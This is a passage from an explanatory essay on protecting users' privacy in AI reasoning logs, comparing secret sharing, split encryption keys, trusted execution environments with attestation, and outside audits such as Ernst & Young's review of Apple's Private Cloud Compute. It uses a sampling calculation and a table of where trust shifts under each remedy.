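Counts suit secret sharing because the operator wants only their sum. A device could turn Reyes's trace into numbers and split those too, but adding her trace to someone else's would produce nonsense. The companion draft includes a method for finding strings that many users submit, which might work for common search terms but wouldn't recover a trace, since almost no two are identical.

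A monitor needs to interpret the text itself. Two organisations could in theory run a language model jointly on their shares of the text, but this takes far more computation than running it on readable text.

An operator could encrypt each stored trace and give half the decryption key to an outside body, so that neither could open the log alone. When an automated monitor flagged one of Reyes's traces, both would have to agree before a reviewer could read it. This would stop the operator's staff from browsing old traces, but the operator could still make an unencrypted copy before storage unless the model also ran in a TEE.

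### What an outside audit can establish

An audit can cover people and procedures that a phone can't check. PCC depends on Apple giving certificates only to genuine, untampered servers, because phones refuse to send data to servers without one. Ernst & Young (2026) examined how Apple controlled this process from May 2025 to April 2026. Each server had to pass five checks before it received a certificate. The auditors concluded that Apple's controls had been effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that it met its commitments.

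The audit included no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services and no tests of physical security at the three outside companies that house some of the servers. The period it covered ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud. Only Apple, members of its security research programme and its enterprise customers may rely on the findings, and other readers must agree not to.

The auditors also note that, as in any such examination, controls can fail to prevent or detect a problem and can weaken after the period examined. By contrast, a phone checks an attestation every time it sends a request, but the attestation covers only the software on that server.

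Suppose an auditor wants to know how well an operator redacts its reasoning log. The auditor reads 300 randomly chosen traces and finds no names. If 1% of all the traces contained a name, the chance of this result would be

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 5%

The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the traces contain names. In a log of one million traces, that could still be almost 10,000. The result also covers only the log that the operator supplied. If engineers keep a second, unredacted copy for debugging and nobody tells the auditor, the auditor won't find out from the sample.

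An outside team can also try to break a system, as the Imperial College team did with Anthropic's summaries. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed one doesn't rule out weaknesses that the team couldn't find with the time and access it had. Auditors learn more if they can choose their own samples, search for undeclared copies, interview engineers and return without notice. But that much access also lets them read more of Reyes's data, so she has to trust them too.

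### Where the trust moves

| Remedy | What users no longer have to take on the operator's word | Whom they have to trust instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TEE with attestation | Which software processes their data, and that administrators can't read it there | The chip maker, the people guarding the machines, and the experts who read the code |
| Secret sharing | That the operator won't look at individual numbers | At least one of the two organisations, and the software on their own device |
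| Outside audit | The particular procedures and records that the auditor tested | The auditor, and still the operator for everything the auditor didn't test |

Attestation could also make it harder for a court to change a system in secret. If a judge ordered Apple to keep users' requests, Apple could write software that did so, but phones would accept it only after its measurement appeared on the public list. Researchers would see the new release, though they might wait up to 90 days to find out what it did. Reyes could then stop using the service, but she couldn't recover requests it had already stored.

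None of these methods controls what a person does after reading a trace. A reviewer may have to open Reyes's trace to decide whether an alert is genuine. A TEE or a split key can limit which traces the reviewer receives and record each access, but the reviewer can still remember that Reyes needs dialysis.
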